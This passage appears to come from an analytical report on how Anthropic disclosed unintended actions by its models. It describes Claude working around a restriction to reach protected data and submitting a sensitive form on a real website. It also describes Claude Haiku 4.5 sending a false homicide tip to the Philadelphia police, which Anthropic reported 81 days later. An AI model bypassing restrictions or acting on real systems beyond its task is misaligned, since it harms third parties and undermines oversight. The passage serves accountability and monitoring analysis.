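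Outsiders still depend heavily on Anthropic for this evidence. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), provides less detail. The cases it describes include Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach protected data. Anthropic judges their impact minimal and withholds the names of the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Readers therefore can't check most of the cases against the organizations' own records.

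One case became public through the organization affected, the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police objected to a delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip. A tamper-evident log would have shortened that delay only if a person or program had been checking it for submissions to real websites.
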